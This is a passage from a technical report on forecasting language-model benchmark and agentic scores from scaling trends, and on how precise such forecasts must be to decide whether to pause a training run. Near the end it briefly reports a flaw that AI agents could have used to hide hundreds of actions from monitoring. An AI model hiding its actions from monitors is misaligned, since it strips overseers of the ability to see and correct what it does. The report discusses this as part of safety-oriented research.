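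Using several cutoffs gives more forecasts. In an invented example, five past models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP scored 28%, 35%, 46%, 58% and 66%. The method draws a straight line through the scores of the two largest models below the cutoff, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The *naive baseline* assumes that the target will score the same as the largest model below the cutoff.

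| Extrapolation factor | Forecast minus actual score (points) | Average size of error | Average size with the naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4, −1, +4 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| 100 | −9, +2 | 5.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 10.0 | 31.0 |

The six forecasts have an average error of 5.0 points, but the only one that extrapolated a thousandfold was off by 10 points. The average would therefore mislead a developer planning an extrapolation that large.

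The choice of baseline matters because a bad one is easy to beat. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) predicted how well existing models would do on newer test questions. Repeating the latest year's score gave about a third less error than averaging the scores from all earlier years. A complicated method with 30% less error than the average would have done worse than repeating the latest score. For scaling forecasts, a straight line is usually harder to beat than the last score, so anyone proposing a more complicated curve should compare it with both.

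Thomas and colleagues also found that the scores of a fixed model can change considerably with the age of the questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest result was a year old instead of a month old. Forecasts for benchmarks that regularly add new questions therefore need wider intervals.

A backtest should check the intervals as well as the central forecasts. If a method gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the past results should fall inside them. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that the 80% intervals of several pretrained models for forecasting time series (such as electricity use) contained too few of the actual values, 71% in the worst case. The intervals of simpler statistical methods were too wide.

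Distinguishing 71% coverage from 80%, an error of that size, takes about 80 independent forecasts. With only ten, even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would contain six or fewer of the results 12% of the time. The coverage tests of capability boundaries described earlier could draw on thousands of published models, but few developers have 80 past runs of their own.

The errors in a backtest already include the noise in the past models' scores, so the forecaster shouldn't add that noise again. Suppose past forecasts typically missed by 5 points on a test with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the curve's error and the test noise are independent, the curve's error is √(5² − 3.7²), or about 3.4 points. If the new model will take a larger test with a standard error of 1.8 points, the forecast's total error is √(3.4² + 1.8²), or about 3.8 points.

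### Single tasks and averages

Heineman's forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model show how much the result depends on the score. The proxy runs had roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer, and the method was the two-step one that Bhagia and colleagues used. The errors are relative to the actual value:

| Forecast | Error in the ordinary score | Error in the loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
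| Social IQa | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Average of 19 knowledge tests | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Average of 4 coding tests | 29.5% | 9.7% |
| Average of 6 mathematics tests | 46.0% | 5.0% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The average of all 30 tests was easier to predict than most single tests, because forecasts that were too high partly cancelled forecasts that were too low. But the mathematics average was harder to predict than GSM8K alone. Several of the other mathematics tests are variants of GSM8K, so the forecast errors probably went in the same direction and didn't cancel.

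A forecast with a small error on an overall average can therefore still be far off on a single benchmark. Epoch AI reported an average error of six points for a tenfold increase in compute, but that figure is also for overall scores, so it is a poor guide to the error on any one test.

Even the error for a single benchmark is uncertain, because it comes from one target. Bhagia and colleagues used the same method, many of the same proxy runs and the same 13-billion-parameter target, but their forecasts missed by 0.7% on MMLU and 17.5% on ARC Challenge, compared with 4.3% and 9.7% here. Details of the fit can evidently change an error by several points, so a small difference between two methods in such a backtest is weak evidence that one is better.

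### How a backtest can flatter a method

Researchers who choose tasks after seeing the results can make almost any method look accurate. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten forecasts will more often than not miss by less than half a point. Leaving out tasks for reasons unrelated to forecast error is less of a problem. Bhagia and colleagues left out two noisy tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, but their average relative error for the 7-billion-parameter target is still just under 6% with both included.

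The selection in *Hinted Scaling Laws* is harder to judge. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded two kinds of model family from their main tests: those in which every model scored zero and those in which every model scored above zero. An ordinary curve has the least information to fit in the cases that are left, so hints probably help less on a typical benchmark than in these tests. The researchers report the other cases in an appendix.

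Counting results overstates the evidence when the models are related or the same model is used more than once. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model may count as ten results, but they provide little more evidence about a forecast than one model would. In the invented backtest above, the largest model was the target of three of the six forecasts, so one unusual score would affect half the results. A stricter test holds out whole model families, including every model derived from them.

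Information about later models can also leak into the fit even when researchers leave out those models' scores. A researcher who already knows that a benchmark levels off at 90% will choose a formula with a ceiling. An AI agent that chooses the formula, as in the tests by Meng and colleagues, may have read about the target model during its own training. *FinForesight* (2026), which tests language models on financial forecasting, found that in 25 of 27 comparisons, models scored higher on periods covered by their training data than on later ones, probably because they remembered some of the outcomes.

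Saturated benchmarks also make a method look better than it is, as with Llama 3 on ARC Challenge. Comparing the method with the naive baseline shows this. If the largest proxy run scores 95% and the target scores 97%, a baseline that predicts the proxy's score is also off by only 2 points.

### Registering a forecast in advance

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing the forecast before the target model is evaluated. They can't change the formula, drop a task or pick a more favourable checkpoint after seeing the result. Marin published its loss forecasts for its large runs in advance, while OpenAI released its GPT-4 predictions only alongside the results.

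Even a careful backtest can differ from a live forecast. In *FinForesight*, models that could search the web freely had an average gap of 0.12 between their backtest and live scores, even when the backtests covered only events after their training data ended. Restricting the search to pages dated before each forecast reduced the gap to 0.06, and the researchers suspect that some of those pages contained later updates. A scaling forecast is a different kind of prediction, but researchers who test a curve on famous models have a similar problem because they already know the scores.

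A useful registration of a forecast contains the predicted score and its interval, the exact benchmark version, the prompt, the number of attempts and the checkpoint that will be scored. It also describes the planned training recipe, so that readers can later tell a bad forecast from a change of plan. The forecaster has to publish the inaccurate forecasts as well as the accurate ones.

One accurate forecast is limited evidence that a method works. If a method's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, its forecast will be within 2 points of the true score about 16% of the time. It has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing that on five independent targets in a row.

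## Predicting performance on agentic tasks

An *agentic task* is a task that a model carries out in many steps using tools, such as fixing a bug in a code repository. The model repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next step until it submits its work or reaches a limit. The *harness* is the software that runs these commands and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

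Ideally, a developer would train small models and use them to forecast how well a much larger one will do at agentic tasks once it is trained. None of the research below includes such a forecast, and no developer seems to have published one, although some may make them privately. Researchers have made easier forecasts instead, predicting the effect of more fine-tuning, the agentic scores of existing models, and the best score anyone will reach by some date.

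### Why small models are a weak guide

Errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The table shows how often a model succeeds if it never corrects its errors and if it corrects half of them:

| Success on each step | Task success, no corrections | Task success, half of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 21% |
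| 95% | 21% | 47% |
| 98% | 55% | 74% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% |

The middle column rises sharply for the same reason that exact-match scores on long answers do. The right-hand column depends on a second ability, recovering from mistakes, which a forecaster can't measure by checking how well a model predicts the steps of a successful attempt. This ability changes a lot late in training. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at what models did after a failed test on SWE-bench Verified, and found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B made a valid new edit 32% of the time as a base model and 64% after post-training.

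Small models often fail almost every task. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on 100 tasks in simulated apps, with four attempts at each. Without extra training, the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.3%, 1.5% and 20.0%. A straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts about 3% for the largest. A power law predicts about 13%, which is closer. But the smallest model's 0.3% is only about one success in 400 attempts, and one more success would have lowered the power-law forecast to about 6%.

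### The harness and the budget

An agentic score depends on both the model and the harness. In tests by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%.

Changing the harness affects some models differently from others, so a forecaster can't correct for a new harness by adding a constant. Qin and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified with two popular harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B from 21.9% to 33.0% but lowered Qwen3-30B from 7.4% to 4.0%. The order of the models changed much less, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between the two harnesses.

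The format of the text can also affect scores substantially. On 100 of the problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% when the whole exchange was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it could reason in ordinary text and put only its commands inside tags. These were base models, which probably depend on familiar formats more than finished models do.

But the harness can still have a large effect on the strongest models' scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on this set of interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high for the first harness and 20 points too low for the second, so a forecast can't be graded unless it specifies the harness.

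A forecast also has to specify the number of attempts. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solved 7.4% of the problems on an average attempt and 24.2% at least once in eight attempts, but it solved no problem all eight times.

More time helps too, and its effect on an average score can be quite regular. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific problems and mathematical proofs. The agents could submit work, get feedback and try again. The average of the best scores so far followed this curve:

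S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score's ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. Khatri and colleagues used the same shape for reinforcement learning. With invented values of 60 points for the ceiling, 3 hours for t_mid and 0.8 for β, the score is 39 points after 6.5 hours, 45 after 12 and 56 after 72.

ByteDance's researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 of 12 hours and predicted the rest. The typical error was below 1 point for every model. However, the extrapolation covers less than a doubling of time, and a best-so-far score can't fall. Averaging across tasks also makes the curve more regular. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, so the curve is little help in predicting whether an agent will finish a particular project by a given time.

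### Testing models before post-training

A developer could avoid part of the problem by measuring agentic ability in base models. Ordinary benchmarks seem to be a poor substitute. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi et al., 2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and found only weak correlations. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

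Ruan and colleagues did predict agent scores from ordinary benchmarks, but their models ranged from weak to strong, and almost any test can separate weak models from strong ones. Models within 2 points of each other on MMLU differ mainly in things that MMLU doesn't measure.

*APTBench* turns successful attempts at agentic tasks into questions that a base model can answer. A question might give the first steps of a bug fix and ask for the next command, or ask which of several plans is best. The test takes little compute, but the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. *APTBench* reports that scores correlate closely with final agentic ability.

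Qin and colleagues (2026) let base models attempt the real tasks. A base model isn't trained to follow a harness's instructions, so the researchers present the task as a log for it to continue. The log opens with three steps from another model's attempt. The researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution. If the base model repeats itself or submits without editing anything, it gets one hint.

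They used this method to follow a 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. The model solved 10.2% of SWE-bench Verified at the end of the second stage and 27.3% at the end of the third, during which the developers added records of agents at work and trained on longer texts. The next two stages together added only 3.4 points. A curve fitted to the first two stages could not have predicted the jump, because it came from a change in the training recipe.

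The method also detected changes that ordinary benchmarks missed. Over the last third of the first stage, the agentic score rose by 2.2 points, while the average of the developers' usual benchmarks rose by 0.25. The method is therefore useful for monitoring a training run, but Qin and colleagues did not use it to forecast a larger model's performance.

It's unclear how much such a score reveals about the finished model. Two of their results are worth comparing:

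| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 74.0% |

The gap between the two models grew from 3.5 points before post-training to almost 25 points after it. The base models had help from the opening steps and the finished models did not, so the gains don't exactly measure what post-training added. But both base models had the same help, so this doesn't explain why one gained so much more than the other. Different developers post-trained them, and differences in their recipes may account for much of the gap.

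When Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, chose a base model for its coding agent, it deliberately ignored agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change agentic ability drastically, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It instead compared the candidates on a question-answering test, on how well they could reconstruct a file after many edits, and on their loss on Cursor's own code.

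Qin and colleagues found that their ranking of base models stayed the same after they gave each model the same light fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning changes a model much less than a long stage of reinforcement learning does, so a developer who plans the latter can't assume that the top-ranked base model will still be ahead afterwards.

### A scaling law for tool-use training

Szot and colleagues tried to predict how much an agent improves with more fine-tuning. They had an AI model write 64 simulated apps, such as shops and messaging services, with a median of 144 functions per app. The model also wrote the data in each app, tasks for an agent, and programs that check whether the agent has completed them.

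Reinforcement learning on every combination of tasks would have cost too much. The researchers therefore collected successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, and trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate them. They trained 849 models on different selections of the data and fitted this formula for each model size:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

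A is the number of apps, T is the number of tasks per app, and S is the number of different databases per task. D measures how much irrelevant data the agent has to search through. σ is the sigmoid function, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first factor sets a ceiling that rises with the variety and complexity of the training data. The second factor describes how close the model gets to this ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows.

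The researchers fitted the formula without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, then used it to predict those runs' scores. The largest of these runs used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. On this scale, 0 is a model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best score any of the trained models reached. If those two scores were 26% and 76%, for example, the errors would be about 1.4 and 8.5 percentage points.

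The number of training tasks predicts performance poorly because the same number can come from very different data. Eight apps with 512 tasks each and 64 apps with 64 tasks each both provide 4,096 tasks. With a few hundred tasks, training on eight apps worked best, but from 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly better. Szot and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models on 32,768 tasks each. The model trained on more varied and complex data solved 45.0% of the harder problems on AppWorld, a separate test of agents that use apps, while the other solved 38.4%.

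The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler formula because the experiment deliberately varied the composition of the data. A developer who always adds data in the same proportions would lose less accuracy by counting only tasks. Szot and colleagues also seem to have chosen their formula after studying results across the whole range of task counts, so the largest runs probably influenced its shape. Half of the combined score came from new apps that the same AI model made in the same way as the training apps, and the researchers warn that the law may not hold for other data.

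More importantly for a developer planning a pretraining run, the law applies to fine-tuning existing models. It has no term for model size, so it can't predict results at 27 billion parameters from those at 9 billion. It could help someone decide what agentic data to buy after pretraining, when the starting model is available to test.

### Predicting agentic scores from cheaper tests

Testing an agent is expensive. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per problem, or about $600 for all 500. Their method predicts the score from ordinary questions that cost a cent or two each.

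They collected the results of 14 models on four agentic benchmarks and 19 ordinary ones. For each agentic benchmark, a program picks 100 ordinary questions. It favours those that rank the models in the same order as the agentic benchmark, and those that capture the main differences between the models' results in general. It then fits a weighted sum of the answers to the agentic scores. To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score:

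| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests for bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| GAIA (research with web browsing) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the worst ranking, probably because the 14 models had similar scores on it. If so, guessing the average would give a small error too. The test was also easier than predicting a truly new model, because several of the models left out had close relatives in the data. When the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 was still there.

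Of the 100 questions chosen to predict performance on SWE-bench Verified, 65 involve images, although the benchmark contains only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate strong models best, while most of the models can already answer the ordinary coding questions. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had a large weight when Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on older agent tests. The questions that predict agentic ability therefore change as models improve, and Song and colleagues advise updating the set of reference models regularly.

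*PACE* predicts the scores of existing models from their answers to 100 questions. To use it before training a model, a developer would have to forecast that model's answers from small models. *PACE*'s weights come from 14 large, finished models, and nobody has shown that they also work for small proxy runs.

### Forecasting the best agents from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues, some of them at Apollo Research, instead tried to predict how well the best agents will do by a given date. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Each method then either predicts the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid, or first predicts a measure of general ability and converts that into a score.

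The forecasts use two measures of general ability. One is the first component from Ruan and colleagues' method, which is close to an average over benchmarks. The other is the model's *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena. A straight line relates compute or release date to each measure, and a sigmoid relates the measure to the score on the agentic task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best rating is 1,250 today and rises by 10 points a month, and that the score is σ((rating − 1,300)/80). The best agent's score should then rise from 35% to 71% in a year. If ratings rise by only 8 points a month, the forecast is 64%.

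The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only errors for models that were the best at their date or level of compute. The typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points were:

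| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date worked best as a starting point for the two-step methods. It reflects both better recipes and more compute, and the best models at any date usually benefit from both. It predicts poorly for models in general because developers also release small models. In a separate test on all the models, predictions from the date alone had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute.

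These results are limited evidence about agents because the six benchmarks included exam questions, mathematics and instruction-following but no agentic tasks. Some test periods lasted only two months, and few models counted as the best of their time, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points is little reason to prefer the method with the lower error. Pimpale and colleagues chose the method with the 9.5-point error for their real forecasts because it uses Elo ratings, which were available for almost all leading models. Developers of these models often keep training compute secret, and some of the benchmark scores needed for the first component were missing.

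For the agentic forecasts, the researchers tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models ran in a simple harness with a command line, a Python program and a file editor, and each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. A second forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, the researchers used scores for eight models from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

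| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best harness | Date of a high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best harness. A score of 1.0 on RE-Bench matches human expert performance. The paper's introduction gives slightly different forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%.

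The forecast of 87% was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the highest scores any developer had announced by January. The difference of about 6 points is within the method's typical backtest error. The sigmoid's ceiling of 100% may explain part of the difference, since it is probably too high given the faulty problems OpenAI's audit found.

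The forecast of 54% for a simple harness was much too low. In November 2025, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored over 74% with their harness, which gives the model little more than a command line. This harness differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the same month, lists scores between 65.8% and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and three openly released models, though some of these may have had more elaborate harnesses.

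Pimpale and colleagues expected a 33-point gap between the simple harness and the best one, but the actual gap was about 7 points. They had warned that their forecasts ignored models such as OpenAI's o1, which use more computing to reason before they answer. Such models can plan and check their work without an elaborate harness, which probably explains why the simple harness did much better than forecast. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts still need a similar check against results with a known harness and number of attempts.

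### Time horizons

METR summarises agentic progress in a single number, a model's *50% time horizon*. It times how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the horizons for recent models by up to 20%.

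Starting from a time horizon of 320 minutes, a year of progress leads to a horizon of about 19 hours at the slower of these rates and 92 hours at the faster one. A good fit to past models isn't enough to determine which rate will continue.

Like the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, this is a trend over release dates. It combines the effects of more compute, better data, post-training and better harnesses, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much a tenfold larger training run would improve performance. It also doesn't predict a model's score on a particular benchmark, because a model can be much better at some kinds of two-hour task than at others.

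The strongest models have also reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and METR did not consider them robust. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which corresponds to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest. A forecast of Sol's horizon could therefore have been wrong by more than a year without anyone being able to tell.

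## How precise a forecast must be to continue a training run

A forecast that misses by several points can still be good enough to act on if the predicted score is far from the level at which the developer would act differently. Several developers have set such levels in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer delays development or release until certain safeguards are in place.

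OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, which place different requirements on a forecast. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. A High model needs safeguards before release, so the developer can finish training, then test the model and prepare the safeguards. A bad forecast mainly causes delay in this case. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, so the developer has to know before the run ends whether the model will reach that level.

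### The decision rule

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test. The safeguards aren't ready, and the forecast final score for the current run is 40%. The developer can pause the run to prepare them or continue without them.

Let a pause cost 1 unit, and let crossing the threshold unprepared cost K units. If p is the chance of crossing, continuing costs p × K on average. Continuing is therefore cheaper only if

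p < 1/K

If the developer counts the cost of a pause only when the pause was unnecessary, the limit becomes 1/(K + 1), which is close to 1/K when K is large.

When forecast errors follow a normal (bell) curve, the chance of crossing is

p = 1 − Φ((threshold − forecast) / standard error)

Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given number of standard deviations, and the standard error is the typical size of the forecast's error. With a standard error of 8 points, the threshold is 1.25 standard errors away and the chance of crossing it is about 11%. With a standard error of 4 points, the threshold is 2.5 standard errors away and the chance is 0.6%.

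If crossing the threshold unprepared is 50 times as bad as pausing, the developer should continue only if the chance of crossing is below 2%. With the less accurate forecast, continuing is on average 5.3 times as bad as pausing, so the developer should pause. With the more accurate one, it is only 0.3 times as bad, so the developer should continue. The chance of crossing is 2% when the forecast is 2.05 standard errors below the threshold, so a forecast 10 points below it justifies continuing only if the standard error is under 10/2.05, or about 4.9 points.

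The table gives the largest acceptable standard error for other cases:

| Distance from forecast to threshold | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 points | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 points | 15.6 | 9.7 | 6.5 |

If forecast errors are normally distributed, halving the distance between the forecast and the threshold halves the acceptable error, while raising the cost ratio from 50 to 1,000 reduces it by only a third. A developer can therefore be quite unsure about the cost ratio and still reach the same decision. If the forecast is exactly at the threshold, the chance of crossing it is 50% however small the error is.

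An error as low as 4.9 points is hard to achieve on a single benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for their 13-billion-parameter model had a typical (root mean square) error of 5.7 points, and one of the agentic forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues missed by about 20 points.

A developer with an 8-point error could pay for more proxy runs to reduce it to 4. The new forecast probably won't still be 40%, because the old one was uncertain. If the 8-point error was accurate, the new forecast will typically be about 7 points higher or lower. There is about a 60% chance that it will be below 41.8%, as it must be to justify continuing. The extra runs are worth buying if they cost much less than a pause.

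### Who pays for a pause

The developer sets the cost ratio by judgement and has a stake in its value, because it pays for a pause while other people may suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. A company that counts only its own losses will set the ratio too low.

Recent pauses at OpenAI give some idea of what a developer loses by pausing training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. It reports that stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research, but gives no figure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that another pause in September put the company at a competitive disadvantage, because it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

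OpenAI proposes shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Pausing would then set a developer back less, so developers following the decision rule would pause more readily. If a pause set a developer back half as much, the ratio in the example would rise from 50 to 100, the limit would fall to 1%, and the largest acceptable error would fall from 4.9 to 4.3 points.

### Errors larger than the normal curve allows

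Scaling forecasts can have large errors that can't be predicted from the small ones, for example when scores jump suddenly or the training recipe changes. Two of the eight benchmarks account for 86% of the squared error in Bhagia's 13-billion-parameter forecasts. A distribution with *heavy tails* has more very large errors than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

The next table repeats the calculation for a threshold 10 points away, using a common heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom):

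| Cost ratio K | Largest acceptable error, normal curve | Largest acceptable error, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |

The heavy tails make almost no difference at a ratio of 50, but at 1,000 they halve the acceptable error, because the decision then depends on forecast errors so rare that no realistic backtest will contain one. A developer who considers crossing the threshold catastrophic therefore can't rely on the normal curve, or on any curve fitted to a few dozen past forecasts.

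For more moderate ratios, a bigger problem is that few developers have enough past forecasts to know their standard error. Suppose the 4-point error comes from only five independent backtests. Even if errors are normal, those five may have been smaller than usual by chance. Allowing for this raises the chance of crossing from 0.6% to 2.7%, which is above the 2% limit, so the developer should pause after all. The developer would need at least eight backtests with the same typical error to bring the chance below 2%.

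### What the threshold stands for

A threshold score, such as 50%, matters because the developer believes that a model with that score could do something dangerous, and this belief is also uncertain. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that developers set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification, and asks whether their tests measure the intended ability.

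Suppose the dangerous ability appears at a score of about 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Combined with a forecast error of 4 points, the total uncertainty is √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 points, and the chance of crossing the threshold is about 8%. Even a perfect forecast would leave a 4.8% chance, so at a cost ratio of 50 the developer could not justify continuing, however many proxy runs it paid for. It would do better to spend the money on pinning down the score at which the ability appears.

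OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyberattacks without a benchmark score, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. With 20 problems, the standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points. OpenAI also relied on experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and a scaling curve can't forecast their judgement.

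Developers could instead set the threshold on something easier to predict. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal favours *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.065 nats is a perplexity of 7.9. A loss forecast with an error of 0.2%, like Marin's, would predict perplexity to within about 0.4%. Almost all the uncertainty would then be about what a model with that perplexity can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

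Reasoning training and other post-training can push a model over a threshold even if it looked safe in pretraining. Suppose the forecast of 40% is for the base model, and post-training usually adds 5 points, give or take 3. The forecast for the finished model is then 45%, with an error of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 0.6% to 16%. This example may understate the risk, since the Qwen and MiMo models that Qin and colleagues tested gained 15 and 36 points on an agentic benchmark. The relevant forecast is for the strongest version anyone will make from the run, with the best harness available.

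### Margins, checkpoints and early safeguards

A developer that can't forecast precisely can act at a lower score than the one it considers hazardous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the most capable ones, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones. Its first evaluations are preliminary and take few resources, so a developer doesn't need to run the full set on a model that is far from dangerous.

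The required margin depends on how often the developer tests. Suppose the developer tests a saved checkpoint every week on 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the score rises by at most 2 points between tests. To keep the chance of missing a crossing of the limit at 2% or less, the margin must cover one week's growth plus 2.05 standard errors, or 6.5 points. With a limit of 50%, the developer therefore pauses if a checkpoint scores 43.5% or higher.

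With a test every four weeks, the margin grows to 12.5 points, so the developer would have to pause at 37.5% even if the run was on course for exactly 40%. Testing can replace a precise long-range forecast only if it is frequent.

The margin should also allow for the time it takes to build the safeguards. If that takes six weeks, the score could rise by another 12 points meanwhile. A developer who wants to avoid pausing has to start building when the score reaches about 31.5%, well before any test shows that the model is dangerous. The developer can use a rough forecast to decide whether to start this month, but not to establish that the run is safe.

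This assumes that scores rise gradually and that checkpoints show what the model can do. If scores on a task jump, they could cross the whole margin between one test and the next. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining also understates the finished model's ability, because the learning rate is still high and the model has had no post-training. The developer can correct for some of this by training a short branch like those Lourie and colleagues used, then lightly post-training it before the test.

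Preparing safeguards early makes crossing the threshold less harmful, so the forecast can be less precise. If partial safeguards make crossing as bad as 10 pauses rather than 50, the developer can accept a 10% chance of crossing and a forecast error of 7.8 points. If the safeguards are complete, the developer can continue the run whatever the forecast is. OpenAI moved in this direction for its lower risk level in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could pose a "High" risk (Coulton, 2025).

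Safeguards use resources even when the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Safeguards can also fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

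### The case for rough forecasts

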